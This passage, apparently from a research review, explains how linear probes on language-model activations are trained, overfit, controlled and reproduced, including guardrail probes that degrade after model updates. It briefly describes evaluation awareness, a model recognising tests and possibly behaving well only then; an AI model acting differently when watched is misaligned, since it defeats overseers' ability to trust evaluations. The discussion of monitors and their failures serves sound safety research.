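Saved activations also take far more space than text. In the OLMo-2-7B example, one layer's activations for 2 million tokens take 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and all 32 layers take more than 500 gigabytes. Saving only the average activation for each text reduces one layer to 82 megabytes, but then the developer can't try other ways of pooling the tokens. Reflection AI's training set has 2.1 billion tokens, so saving a single layer of Beam would take about 22 terabytes. Training on long prompts cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the processors' memory and the software had to keep moving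 them in and out.

Labels can cost more than training the probe. Reflection AI's procedure made several calls to a language model for each of its million chunks, and its probe was still improving when the labels ran out. Anthropic's linear probe needed less labelled data, reaching its best performance with about a quarter of the available exchanges. This may be partly because Reflection AI's probe was a recurrent network, which can learn more complex patterns than a weighted sum and so benefits more from extra data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, a simpler probe without memory did about as well as the recurrent one in Reflection AI's tests, but it fell behind with more.

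A fine-tuned classifier needs labels too, and one that runs as a separate model needs its own GPU memory the whole time it runs. But a separate classifier can keep working unchanged when the developer replaces the chatbot, while a probe depends on one model's activations, so it needs testing again after every update.

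## Why a small probe can still overfit

A linear probe can overfit, meaning it fits accidents of its training examples that don't hold for new ones, even though it has less than a millionth as many weights as the model that supplies its features. The risk depends on how many features the probe has compared with the number of labelled examples. Many probes have more features than examples and can fit any labels, including random ones.

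### Fitting random labels

In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover calculated how often a linear classifier can fit labels that carry no information. Suppose that n points have d features each, and that a coin toss decides each point's label. Suppose also that the points are in general position, which means that every set of d or fewer of them is linearly independent. The probability that some flat boundary through the origin separates the two labels perfectly is

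P = 2^(1−n) × Σ C(n−1, k), summed over k from 0 to d−1

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. A probe's constant b frees the boundary from the origin and counts as one more feature.

The earlier example of sincere and sarcastic reviews had four points and two features, so n = 4 and, counting the constant as a third feature, d = 3. The formula gives (1 + 3 + 3)/8 = 7/8, so a linear probe can produce 14 of the 16 possible labellings. The two exceptions are the same-sign rule from that example and its opposite.

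Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Take a labelling of the existing points that a boundary can separate. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, and one separable labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is the number separable in d−1 dimensions. Writing S(n, d) for the number of separable labellings, this gives

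S(n+1, d) = S(n, d) + S(n, d−1)

and repeating the step leads to Cover's formula.

The formula also gives the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n−1 coin tosses. Activations in the language model Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, so d = 3,584. With 700 labelled examples, 699 tosses can never give 3,584 heads, so P = 1 and a probe can separate every possible labelling. P falls from about 98% at 7,000 examples to one half at 7,168, where n = 2d, and to about 2% at 7,350.

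A probe that joins all the layers has far more features than a probe on a single layer. For OLMo-2-7B, 32 layers of 4,096 numbers give 131,072 features, so the probe can fit any labelling of that many examples, and P falls to one half only at about 262,000 examples. Uddin and colleagues trained a probe on 192 activations, which had 196,608 features and, in the smaller of the two main settings, 512 training labels.

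Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that such a probe has learned anything. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) also studies how many training examples are needed to determine the label of a new point. A new point is ambiguous if two boundaries both fit the training data perfectly but give it different labels. These are the cases that double in Orhan's proof, so for random labels the probability of ambiguity is S(n, d−1)/S(n, d). When d is large, this stays close to 1 until n = 2d and then falls as 1/(n/d − 1). With 3,584 features, about half of new points are still ambiguous at 10,752 examples, and about a tenth at 39,424.

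With 700 examples and 3,584 features, every new text in general position is ambiguous, even if the labels are real. For any probe that fits the training data perfectly, another fits it equally well but classifies the new text the opposite way. The prediction therefore depends on which of these probes the training method produces.

### What keeps memorisation in check

In practice, the preferred probe is often good. The 192-activation probe averaged 92.5% on test data, even though it had 384 features for every label.

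Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined in *RAPTOR* how to choose among probes that classify every training example correctly. A linear boundary separated the labels perfectly in 152 of the 168 single-layer training sets they checked. In those cases, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution, because the weights can grow without limit while the training loss keeps falling. For instance, a correctly classified example with a score of 2 before the sigmoid has a loss of 0.127. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 4 and cuts the loss to 0.018, and doubling them again cuts it to 0.0003, without changing any decision.

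The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a cost for large weights. Gao and colleagues minimise

average loss + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

with a larger λ forcing smaller weights. This penalty also affects which features the probe uses. Suppose that activations vary by about 10 units along one direction and by 0.1 along another. To move the score by 1, the probe needs a weight of 0.1 on the first direction, which adds 0.01 to the sum of squares, or a weight of 10 on the second, which adds 100. The penalised probe therefore relies on the ways in which texts differ most. To fit random labels, it would usually have to exploit tiny differences at a high cost.

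Choosing the penalty λ on validation data for each model, layer and dataset, instead of using a fixed value, raised accuracy at the best layer by an average of 3.1 points across six models and six datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 77.0% on hateful posts but fell from 99.8% to 99.5% on simple statements about cities. The learned direction also became more stable. When the researchers repeatedly dropped 20% of the examples and retrained, the typical cosine similarity between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one. The difference between class averages was even more stable, but about four points less accurate at the best layer.

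Regularisation works well if the property varies along a few prominent directions. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested this for abstract concepts such as ambition in *What are They Thinking?*. They trained probes on only the top principal components, which are the directions of greatest variation. In layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, 80 components gave 80% accuracy, compared with 91% for all 4,096. In the last layer, the figures were 88% and 92%. A probe with 80 features can no longer fit most random labellings beyond about 160 examples, so most of the signal was available to a probe with little capacity to memorise.

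The missing 4 to 11 points must come from less prominent directions. A strong penalty suppresses these directions along with the noise, a weak one lets both through, and only more labels can separate them. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained probes on activations with 5,376 numbers and included a positive control, a property that a working probe should find. Accuracy on the control rose from 0.394 to 0.621 and then 0.752 as the training set grew. With only the smallest set, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model did not represent the property.

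Flexible probes can overfit much more severely. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports the top-ten accuracy of neural-network probes with 1,024 hidden units, meaning how often the correct answer was among a probe's ten highest-ranked predictions. Of the 591 probes with at least 95% top-ten accuracy on their training examples, 165 had at least 50% on the test examples. The other 426 had less than 10%.

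### When the test score is too high

A held-out test showed that those 426 probes had overfit. Such a test works only if the test data did not influence the choice of probe and do not repeat the training data.

Choosing a layer is the easiest way to break the first condition. Suppose the labels are random, so every probe has a true accuracy of 50%, and the test set has 100 examples. Each score then has a standard error of 5 points. A researcher who trains a probe on each of 32 layers and reports the best test score can expect about 60% if the scores are independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the actual inflation is smaller, but even the best of five independent scores averages 56%.

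Gao and colleagues avoid this by choosing the layer with the best validation accuracy and then reporting its test accuracy. Kramár and colleagues similarly chose random seeds on validation data. A separate validation set leaves fewer labeled examples for training, but nested cross-validation doesn't need one. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* for probes on activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. The probes predicted whether copying an activation into a run where the model answers immediately would make the answer correct.

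The researchers divided the questions into five parts and tested a probe on each part in turn. They used only the other four parts to choose among eight penalty strengths, training on three and checking on the fourth in each possible way, then retrained on all four with the best penalty. The part used for testing therefore had no influence on the penalty. This takes 5 × (8 × 4 + 1) = 165 training runs for each task and layer, which is practical for a linear probe.

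Near-duplicates violate the second condition. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 texts consists of 500 pairs that differ by a word or two and share a label. If a researcher randomly picks 800 texts for training, about 80% of the test texts will have their near-duplicate in the training set. A probe that only memorises would get those right and guess on the rest, scoring about 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. On new texts it would score 50%.

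The remedy is a grouped split, which keeps related examples on the same side. Mehrafarin and Konstas collected an average of 185 activations per question from Llama 3.1 8B, one for each token of the reasoning. Activations from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, and a random split would have put some from nearly every chain on both sides, so they assigned each whole question to one of the five parts.

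A small test set can give a misleading accuracy even with a clean split. A probe that classifies 17 of 20 examples correctly scores 85%, but the 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from 64% to 95%. With 1,700 correct out of 2,000, the score is the same, but the interval runs from 83.4% to 86.5%.

Related test examples provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Some of the test sets in *Steerable but Not Decodable* have about 80 examples, made by putting ten inputs into eight templates. If a probe for a yes-or-no property got 64 of 80 independent examples right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would be 70% to 87%. If the eight versions of each input always succeed or fail together, the result is equivalent to 8 out of 10, and the interval is 49% to 94%, which includes the 50% expected from random guessing. Resampling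 whole inputs, rather than single examples, gives an interval that accounts for this dependence.

A permutation test shows how high a score can get by luck. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the procedure and records the score, perhaps 99 times. If no shuffled run reaches the real score, the p-value is 1/100. Each run must repeat every choice the researcher made. In the example with 32 layers, shuffled runs that also pick the best layer would often reach 60%, so a real score of 61% could plausibly be luck.

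The shuffling also has to keep related examples together. Sion tested whether activations reveal which of two rejected paths continues further in a puzzle, using pairs of puzzles with opposite answers. Independent guesses get both puzzles in a pair right 25% of the time, but a probe that always gives opposite answers within a pair gets both right 50% of the time, even if it chooses at random which puzzle gets which answer. A rate of 40% is therefore not evidence that the probe can find the right answer. Sion found this problem in simulations before collecting the data, so the final test used accuracy on single puzzles and randomised whole families of related puzzles. Accuracy was 52.1% (p = 0.18).

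A very small p-value rules out chance, but the probe may still be relying on a misleading cue. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), a probe with 100% accuracy and p < 0.0002 had learned to recognise the format of the questions.

### Control tasks

A held-out test won't reveal memorisation if the test data repeat what the probe memorised. For example, a probe that labels parts of speech can memorise "table" as a noun, then label it correctly from memory when the word reappears in the test sentences.

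Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can gain by memorising. Their probes used activations from the first layer of ELMo to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "table" might always be tagged as an adverb. The random tags follow no grammatical rule, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

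| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes score almost the same on the real tags but very differently on the random ones. The large neural network's 0.1-point lead over the linear probe on the real tags could come entirely from its greater ability to memorise words. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. With 1,024 features and about 950,000 training words, it had far too many examples to fit an arbitrary label for each one, but the same words recurred, so it could memorise their tags.

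Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off part of the network during training, did not help here. Stopping training early also had little effect on this task. Fewer hidden units, stronger weight penalties and smaller training sets each raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, at least for some settings.

A harder task showed the limits of using only linear probes. The probe had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends, and the control task assigned each word a random rule, such as always pointing to the first word in the sentence. The simplest probe, which was bilinear, scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control. A network with one hidden layer did better on the control (93.0%) than on the real task (92.3%). After the researchers tuned both for selectivity, the best network was still more accurate than the bilinear probe, at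 92.8% to 91.0%. Some of the grammatical information may therefore be available only to a nonlinear probe.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with tagging. Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have relied on memorised words, not that it did so on the real task.

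### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how hard it is to learn the labels from the activations, as well as how accurately a probe predicts them. In the paper's setup, Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits for p = 0.9, 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 3.3 bits for p = 0.1.

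Bob has no trained probe at the start, so they build one together. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels at full cost, which is log₂ K bits each for K categories. Both train the same probe on these labels, and Alice uses it to send the next 0.1% more cheaply. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total is

bits = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(each later label, from the probe trained on the earlier blocks)

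where t₁ is the size of the first block. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, the probe finds it early and the total is small. If the probe has to memorise, it predicts poorly until it has seen most of the data. In a second version, Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a complicated probe costs more.

Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment using a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives the code lengths from the second version, and the first version showed the same pattern.

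| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 | 267 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 | 612 |

On the word embeddings, which do not depend on context, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but their code was over 60% longer. On the first layer, accuracy for the two sets of tags differed by less than six points, while code length differed by a factor of more than five. The training method also removed units the probe did not need. On the first layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

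Ranking the tasks by code length was also less sensitive to the design of the probe. Across ten designs tested on the word embeddings, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while the real tags had the shorter code in all ten. This is a good reason to use code length to study the model. Code length is less useful to a developer who needs to know how many errors a filter will make. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

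### When the control misranks the probes

Selectivity rests on the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that trains a prefix, a set of artificial tokens placed before the text, so that the frozen model itself outputs the answer. They tested all three on normal GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing about language.

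| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, GPT-2 with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% |
| Neural-network probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% |

The prefix is the worst of the three by selectivity, but the best by how little it learns by itself. On the random-weight model, it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), while the other two learn a good deal.

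The random tags were also much harder to learn when the model had random weights. Accuracy fell to 7.7% for the prefix, 45.7% for the neural network and 35.8% for the linear probe. Success on the control task therefore also depends on the model's activations, presumably because pretraining makes words easier to tell apart. A good language model can lower a probe's selectivity just by representing words clearly.

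The random-weight comparison does not isolate the probe's own ability either. The prefix works through the model's layers, so random weights may prevent it from learning anything. Li and colleagues say the reason for its behaviour needs further study. The results support reporting both controls and using selectivity to compare similar kinds of probes on the same activations.

### How researchers use selectivity in 2026

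Barez and colleagues list control-task baselines first among their standards for probing research. Recent papers often cite Hewitt and Liang for such a baseline, but some of these papers use controls that cannot detect memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's control could detect it because the same words appeared with the same random tags in both the training and test data.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) uses a control that gives each question in a visual test a random answer from A to D. Learning some of these answers doesn't help a probe predict the others. If the paper scores the control by cross-validation, as it does the main probe, the control's accuracy should therefore stay near 25% however flexible the probe is. Selectivity, the main probe's accuracy minus the control's, is then little more than accuracy minus chance. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on random labels and scored them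 on the real test labels. Accuracy fell to about 50%, but it would have fallen that far even if the probes had memorised every random label. Both controls can reveal errors in the procedure, such as test labels leaking into training, but they don't measure how much a probe can memorise.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) studies models that track a changing quantity through a sequence. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences, so that a probe can use only position to predict them. The swap was repeated ten times for each of three model seeds. On a task with two possible answers, control accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored almost 100%, so knowing the position couldn't explain their success.

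Mehrafarin and Konstas adapt the original idea most closely. In their data, activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could do well from the position alone. Positions recur across questions as words recur across sentences, so one control gives each position a fixed random label. The other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.84, which was 0.22 above the first control and 0.28 above the second. For one task on Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was only 0.52, slightly below the first control, so the probe had learned nothing useful.

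### Fine-tuning has more capacity and a better start

Full fine-tuning can overfit in the same way, and it has much more capacity. A model's output changes almost linearly with small changes to its weights, so each weight acts roughly like a feature in Cover's formula. With 7.3 billion weights, OLMo-2-7B could fit random labels on any realistic training set.

In the tests of Uddin and colleagues, fine-tuning's lead over the last-layer probe was largest with the fewest labels, even though the number of trained parameters suggests that fine-tuning should do worst when labels are scarce. This is probably because fine-tuning starts from weights that already process language well, and a short run with small steps keeps it near them, while the probe's weights have to be learned from scratch. Similarly, in the prefix experiment, training the same number of parameters gave 94% accuracy on a pretrained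 model and 13% on a random one.

Starting from pretrained weights protects a fine-tuned model from overfitting only while the weights stay close to their starting values. A high learning rate or many passes through a small dataset can move them far enough for the model to memorise the labels. Developers therefore use validation data to choose the learning rate and decide when to stop training, just as they use it to set the strength of a probe's regularisation penalty.

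Duplicates and small test sets inflate the scores of both methods equally, but choosing the best of many attempts is a greater danger with probes, because they take so little compute to train. From one set of saved activations, a researcher can train 1,280 candidate probes by combining 32 layers, eight penalties and five pooling rules. Researchers rarely fine-tune a model more than a few times. If they select both the best probe and the best fine-tuned model by test score, the comparison favours the probe.

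## Whether the same result can be obtained again

People call a result reproducible when retraining gives the same classifier, when another team reaches the same conclusion with its own prompts and software, or when a classifier keeps working after the developer updates the model. Probes do better than fine-tuned models when someone repeats the training, have no clear advantage when another team repeats the research, and usually do worse than a separate fine-tuned classifier when the monitored model changes.

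### Training the same classifier twice

Training a regularised logistic regression to the end on the same stored features and labels gives the same probe each time, apart from rounding, because the objective has exactly one minimum. The objective is the average loss plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. If two different lists of weights, w₁ and w₂, both minimised it, their midpoint (w₁ + w₂)/2 would give a lower value, which is a contradiction. The loss is convex, so at the midpoint it is no higher than the average of the two losses, while the penalty is lower than the average of the two penalties by λ/8 times the sum of the squared differences between w₁ and w₂.

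Fine-tuning is not guaranteed to give the same result with a different random seed. Its loss has many minima, and the seed determines the starting weights of the classification head, the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the starting values of the matrix A. Bui and Wang (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large repeatedly on six tasks, changing only the seed, in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*. They also tested a modified training method.

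| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning, mean | Standard deviation | Modified method, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 74.1% | 14.5 | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| COPA (choosing a cause or an effect) | 74.7% | 15.7 | 88.1% | 3.2 |
| RTE (whether one sentence follows from another) | 76.2% | 15.4 | 83.6% | 1.6 |
| BoolQ (yes-no questions) | 83.2% | 7.4 | 85.7% | 0.2 |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 84.9% | 5.3 | 88.4% | 1.2 |
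| CoLA (acceptable sentences) | 79.0% | 8.5 | 84.9% | 1.1 |

Standard deviations this large come from a mix of good runs and complete failures. On COPA, a model that always gives the same answer can score 55%. If four runs in ten scored 55% and the other six scored 88%, the mean would be 74.8% and the standard deviation about 16 points, close to the measured values.

In the worst fine-tuning failures, the model puts every text in the same category. Bui and Wang found that the activations going into the head had become nearly identical for all texts, so the head could only give them all about the same probability. Training can get stuck in this state. Suppose 55 of 100 examples are positive and the model gives every example a probability of 0.55. Each positive example pushes the output up in proportion to its error of 0.45, and each negative one pushes it down in proportion to its error of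 0.55. These pushes cancel (55 × 0.45 − 45 × 0.55 = 0), so the weights stop changing while 45 examples are still wrong. A linear probe cannot get stuck this way, because its features are fixed and differ between texts.

The modified method gives less weight to examples the model already classifies correctly, so they no longer cancel out the others. Averaging the predictions of nine ordinary fine-tuned models gave similar accuracy and even less variation, but it takes nine times as much training.

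Alderete and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dodge and colleagues in which changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 6 to 10 points in BERT-large's fine-tuning scores on small datasets. The same year, Mosbach and colleagues observed that gradients were much smaller in failed runs than in successful ones.

The variation is much smaller with more data and better settings. Alderete and colleagues trained their 400-million-parameter encoder on about 29,000 prompts with 15 seeds per method. At conventional learning rates, the standard deviation was 0.4 points for full fine-tuning and 2.0 for LoRA. After they searched for better rates, it was about 0.6 points for both. Much of LoRA's instability therefore came from a learning rate that was too high.

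Even this variation matters when two methods are close. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × standard deviation / difference)²

runs of each method. Detecting a difference of half a point takes 23 runs of each if the standard deviation is 0.6, and about 250 if it is 2. The comparison between the frozen method of Uddin and colleagues and full fine-tuning involved differences of about half a point.

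The error bars in most papers cover only the choice of test examples, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that this variation was about twice as large as the usual error bar. The random seed can also affect behaviour that the developer did not mean to change. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on a general dataset had a harmfulness score between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on the seed.

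The probe's advantage has limits, because a different sample of training texts still gives a different probe. Neural-network probes also vary with the random seed because their training loss has many minima, which is why Kramár and colleagues could choose among 100 copies of each design. Closed-form classifiers like those of Uddin and colleagues don't vary with the seed. A team can publish the weights of its fine-tuned classifier so that other people can run exactly the same one, but those who repeat the training can't be sure of getting an equally good classifier.

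### Sharing features instead of models

Because a probe needs only activations and labels, a team can publish both and let others repeat its experiments without running the language model. *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues for sharing them in research on reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots.

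The stored features are 2,048 numbers per answer, taken from Gemma 2B. With 10,000 training examples, a classifier made of decision trees took 8 seconds to train on an ordinary processor, and a small neural network took 28 seconds. Fine-tuning Gemma 2B with LoRA took 4,755 seconds on a GPU.

Stored features also make testing much faster. In a common test, the reward model picks the best of 500 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. Running this test for three language models and two tasks requires scoring 6 million answers, which can take a 2-billion-parameter reward model more than 100 GPU-hours. With stored features, the language model has to process the answers only once. The features for each million answers take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and anyone who downloads them can test a new reward model in about a minute.

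Sun and colleagues used this method to repeat earlier research on whether averaging several reward models makes them harder to exploit. They covered 240 combinations of classifier, task, language model, label quality and number of labels. They ran each combination five times, with ten models to average in each run, for a total of about 12,000 small models. If each had taken as long to train as the LoRA run, training them all on one GPU would have taken almost two years.

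Classifiers trained on frozen representations had scores that varied less between runs than those of fine-tuned reward models. This stability is not guaranteed, because neither decision trees nor neural networks have a single best solution that training is sure to find. The classifiers matched fine-tuned Gemma 2B at judging harmlessness but did worse at judging helpfulness, where fine-tuning gained more from additional and cleaner labels. The labels came from an existing reward model with artificial errors added, which makes the experiment easy to repeat but a less direct test of human preferences.

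Publishing features fixes every choice made in extracting them, such as the layer, the pooling rule and the prompt. Someone who downloads the features can check the classifier but not those choices.

### When the same text gives different numbers

Running the same model on the same text twice can give slightly different activations, because computers round after each addition and the result depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. The order changes in practice because a server processes each request together with whatever others have arrived, and GPU programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes (*LLM-42*, 2026).

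*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of a model's most likely token varied with batch size. The average standard deviation was between 0.002 and 0.005 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and below 0.001 in FP16, which keeps more digits.

A small difference in a model's activations can change one word of a generated answer, and then everything after it, but it has much less effect on a probe that scores a fixed prompt. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, ran the same Mistral-7B model on two types of GPU. The activations were identical at only one of 17 layers, but the probe's false positive rate on one machine was within 0.3% of its value on the other.

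Hosting can make a larger difference. Companies that offer the same open model may format prompts differently or store the weights with less precision, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that a model's performance can vary between providers. If only one company hosts a model and then withdraws it, nobody can use it to extract features from new texts. Researchers could still repeat experiments on the stored features, but there would be no running model for the resulting probes to monitor.

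### One method and opposite conclusions

A probe can be almost perfectly repeatable and still support a conclusion that another team would not reach. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers worry that a model with this ability could behave well only during tests.

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) both measured how well a model's activations separate prompts that announce a test from prompts that look like ordinary use. They subtracted the average activation for one kind of prompt from the average for the other, used the resulting direction to score a separate set of prompts, and reported how far the AUROC was from 0.5 at the best layer. Chaudhary and colleagues reported that this distance rises with model size, while Manek reported that it falls.

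The method does not specify how to present a prompt as a test. Noël wrote six ways to do this and six ways to present a prompt as ordinary use, which gave 36 pairs, and used the same task texts with every pair. For each pair, Noël built a direction in four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and calculated the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

When the wording for the test stayed the same and only the wording for ordinary use changed, the correlations were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Across all 36 pairs of wordings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. A researcher who chose one pair in good faith could therefore have reported either that larger models are more aware of tests or that they are less aware of them.

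A correlation from four models is weak evidence by itself. If the scores had nothing to do with size and followed a normal distribution, every value between −1 and +1 would be equally likely. Noël therefore repeated the calculation on separate halves of the scoring prompts. The slopes for the 36 pairs agreed closely between the halves (reliability 0.87), so each pair's trend was consistent. Positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families, ranging from −0.62 to almost +1 across six sizes of Qwen3 and from −0.84 to almost +1 across four sizes of OLMo-2.

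The directions followed the same pattern. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. Repeating the procedure exactly would not have revealed that the direction depends on the choice of wordings.

Noël then divided the variation in the scores among its sources, using a method from psychology called generalizability theory. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of it. The reliability of a comparison between models is

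reliability = M / (M + P/k + I/n + R/(k × n))

M is the variance due to the models. P measures how much the differences between models depend on the prompt pair, I measures how much they depend on the scoring prompts, and R is the remaining variance. The researcher uses k prompt pairs and n samples of scoring prompts. A reliability of 1 would mean that the comparison depends only on the models.

With one pair and one sample, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021, which implies that P is more than 45 times as large as M. Unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.54. The models rank in a different order from pair to pair, so a larger test set makes the order measured for one pair more precise but no more likely to hold for other pairs.

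Noël aimed for a reliability of 0.80, a conventional standard. Reaching it would take about nine pairs if the models differed as much as the published scores suggest, or ten based on the OLMo-2 results. With the differences measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough.

Unstated details of the software mattered even more than the prompts. Published descriptions do not specify which layers to consider when choosing the best one, whether to leave out blank tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, or how the prompt file marks the end of a line. Noël wrote 12 versions of the program, all consistent with the published description. When the analysis included the choice of version, that choice accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other source.

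Such a detail can decide a result, as it can with Manek's published code, which contains two ways of formatting the prompts and no record of which one produced the published scores. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the published score was 0.211. Noël compared this with the scores of directions made from the same activations after randomly swapping the labels, which should carry no information about testing. These directions averaged 0.148 under one format, two standard deviations below the published score, and 0.206 under the other, almost equal to it. Over four models and two formats, they scored between 70% and 116% of the published scores, partly because the two groups of scoring prompts differ in obvious ways.

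Some of the released data files also had their rows and columns swapped relative to the rest. Scoring these files as stored reproduced the published figure, but scoring them with the axes corrected did not, and the sign of the relationship with model size depended on which orientation was right. Noël could find this only because both teams had released their files. The files also partly supported the finding of Chaudhary and colleagues, whose reported correlation fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after a correction for choosing the best layer.

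Other results cannot be checked, including, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) say in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, part of their own work. Their files for OLMo-2 contain the probes' scores but not the program that trained the probes, so nobody can tell how that program chose the layer.

Noël's percentages depend on the study's design. A narrower set of wordings would have produced less variation, and most of the figures come from four models in one family. The prompts always mattered, but to widely different degrees. The reliability with a single pair ranged from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families.

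The results also apply mainly to probes that researchers use to compare models. An engineer building a filter can test different wordings on labelled examples and keep the one that makes the fewest errors. Fine-tuning experiments can also depend on seemingly minor choices. When Alderete and colleagues tested their decoder on ordinary text, full fine-tuning led LoRA by 2.8 points, but LoRA led by 2.9 points when they converted the same test to capital letters.

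### Probes that go stale

A probe trained on a model's activations may become less accurate after an update changes those activations. Evan Duan measured how often this happens in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*.

Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and prompts that the model should refuse. The probes stayed fixed while Duan updated the models in up to 12 ways. Some updates used quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA to train the model on general instructions, on safety or on removing personal information. Quantised LoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantised model. With six layers and five random training subsets per probe, this gave 2,520 test cases.

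| Update | Cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all types | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Quantised LoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantisation is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, and it evidently leaves most activations nearly the same too, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change the behaviour. The results for ordinary and merged LoRA are almost the same because merging only changes how the software stores the update. The 2,520 cases come from 21 updated models, so the percentages are less certain than the number of cases suggests.

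Large drops were much more common for probes for personal information (57% of cases) than for refusal probes (8%). Duan suggests that a narrow property, such as whether a text contains a phone number, may depend on small differences between activations that fine-tuning easily disturbs. Some of the updates also trained the models on how to handle personal information.

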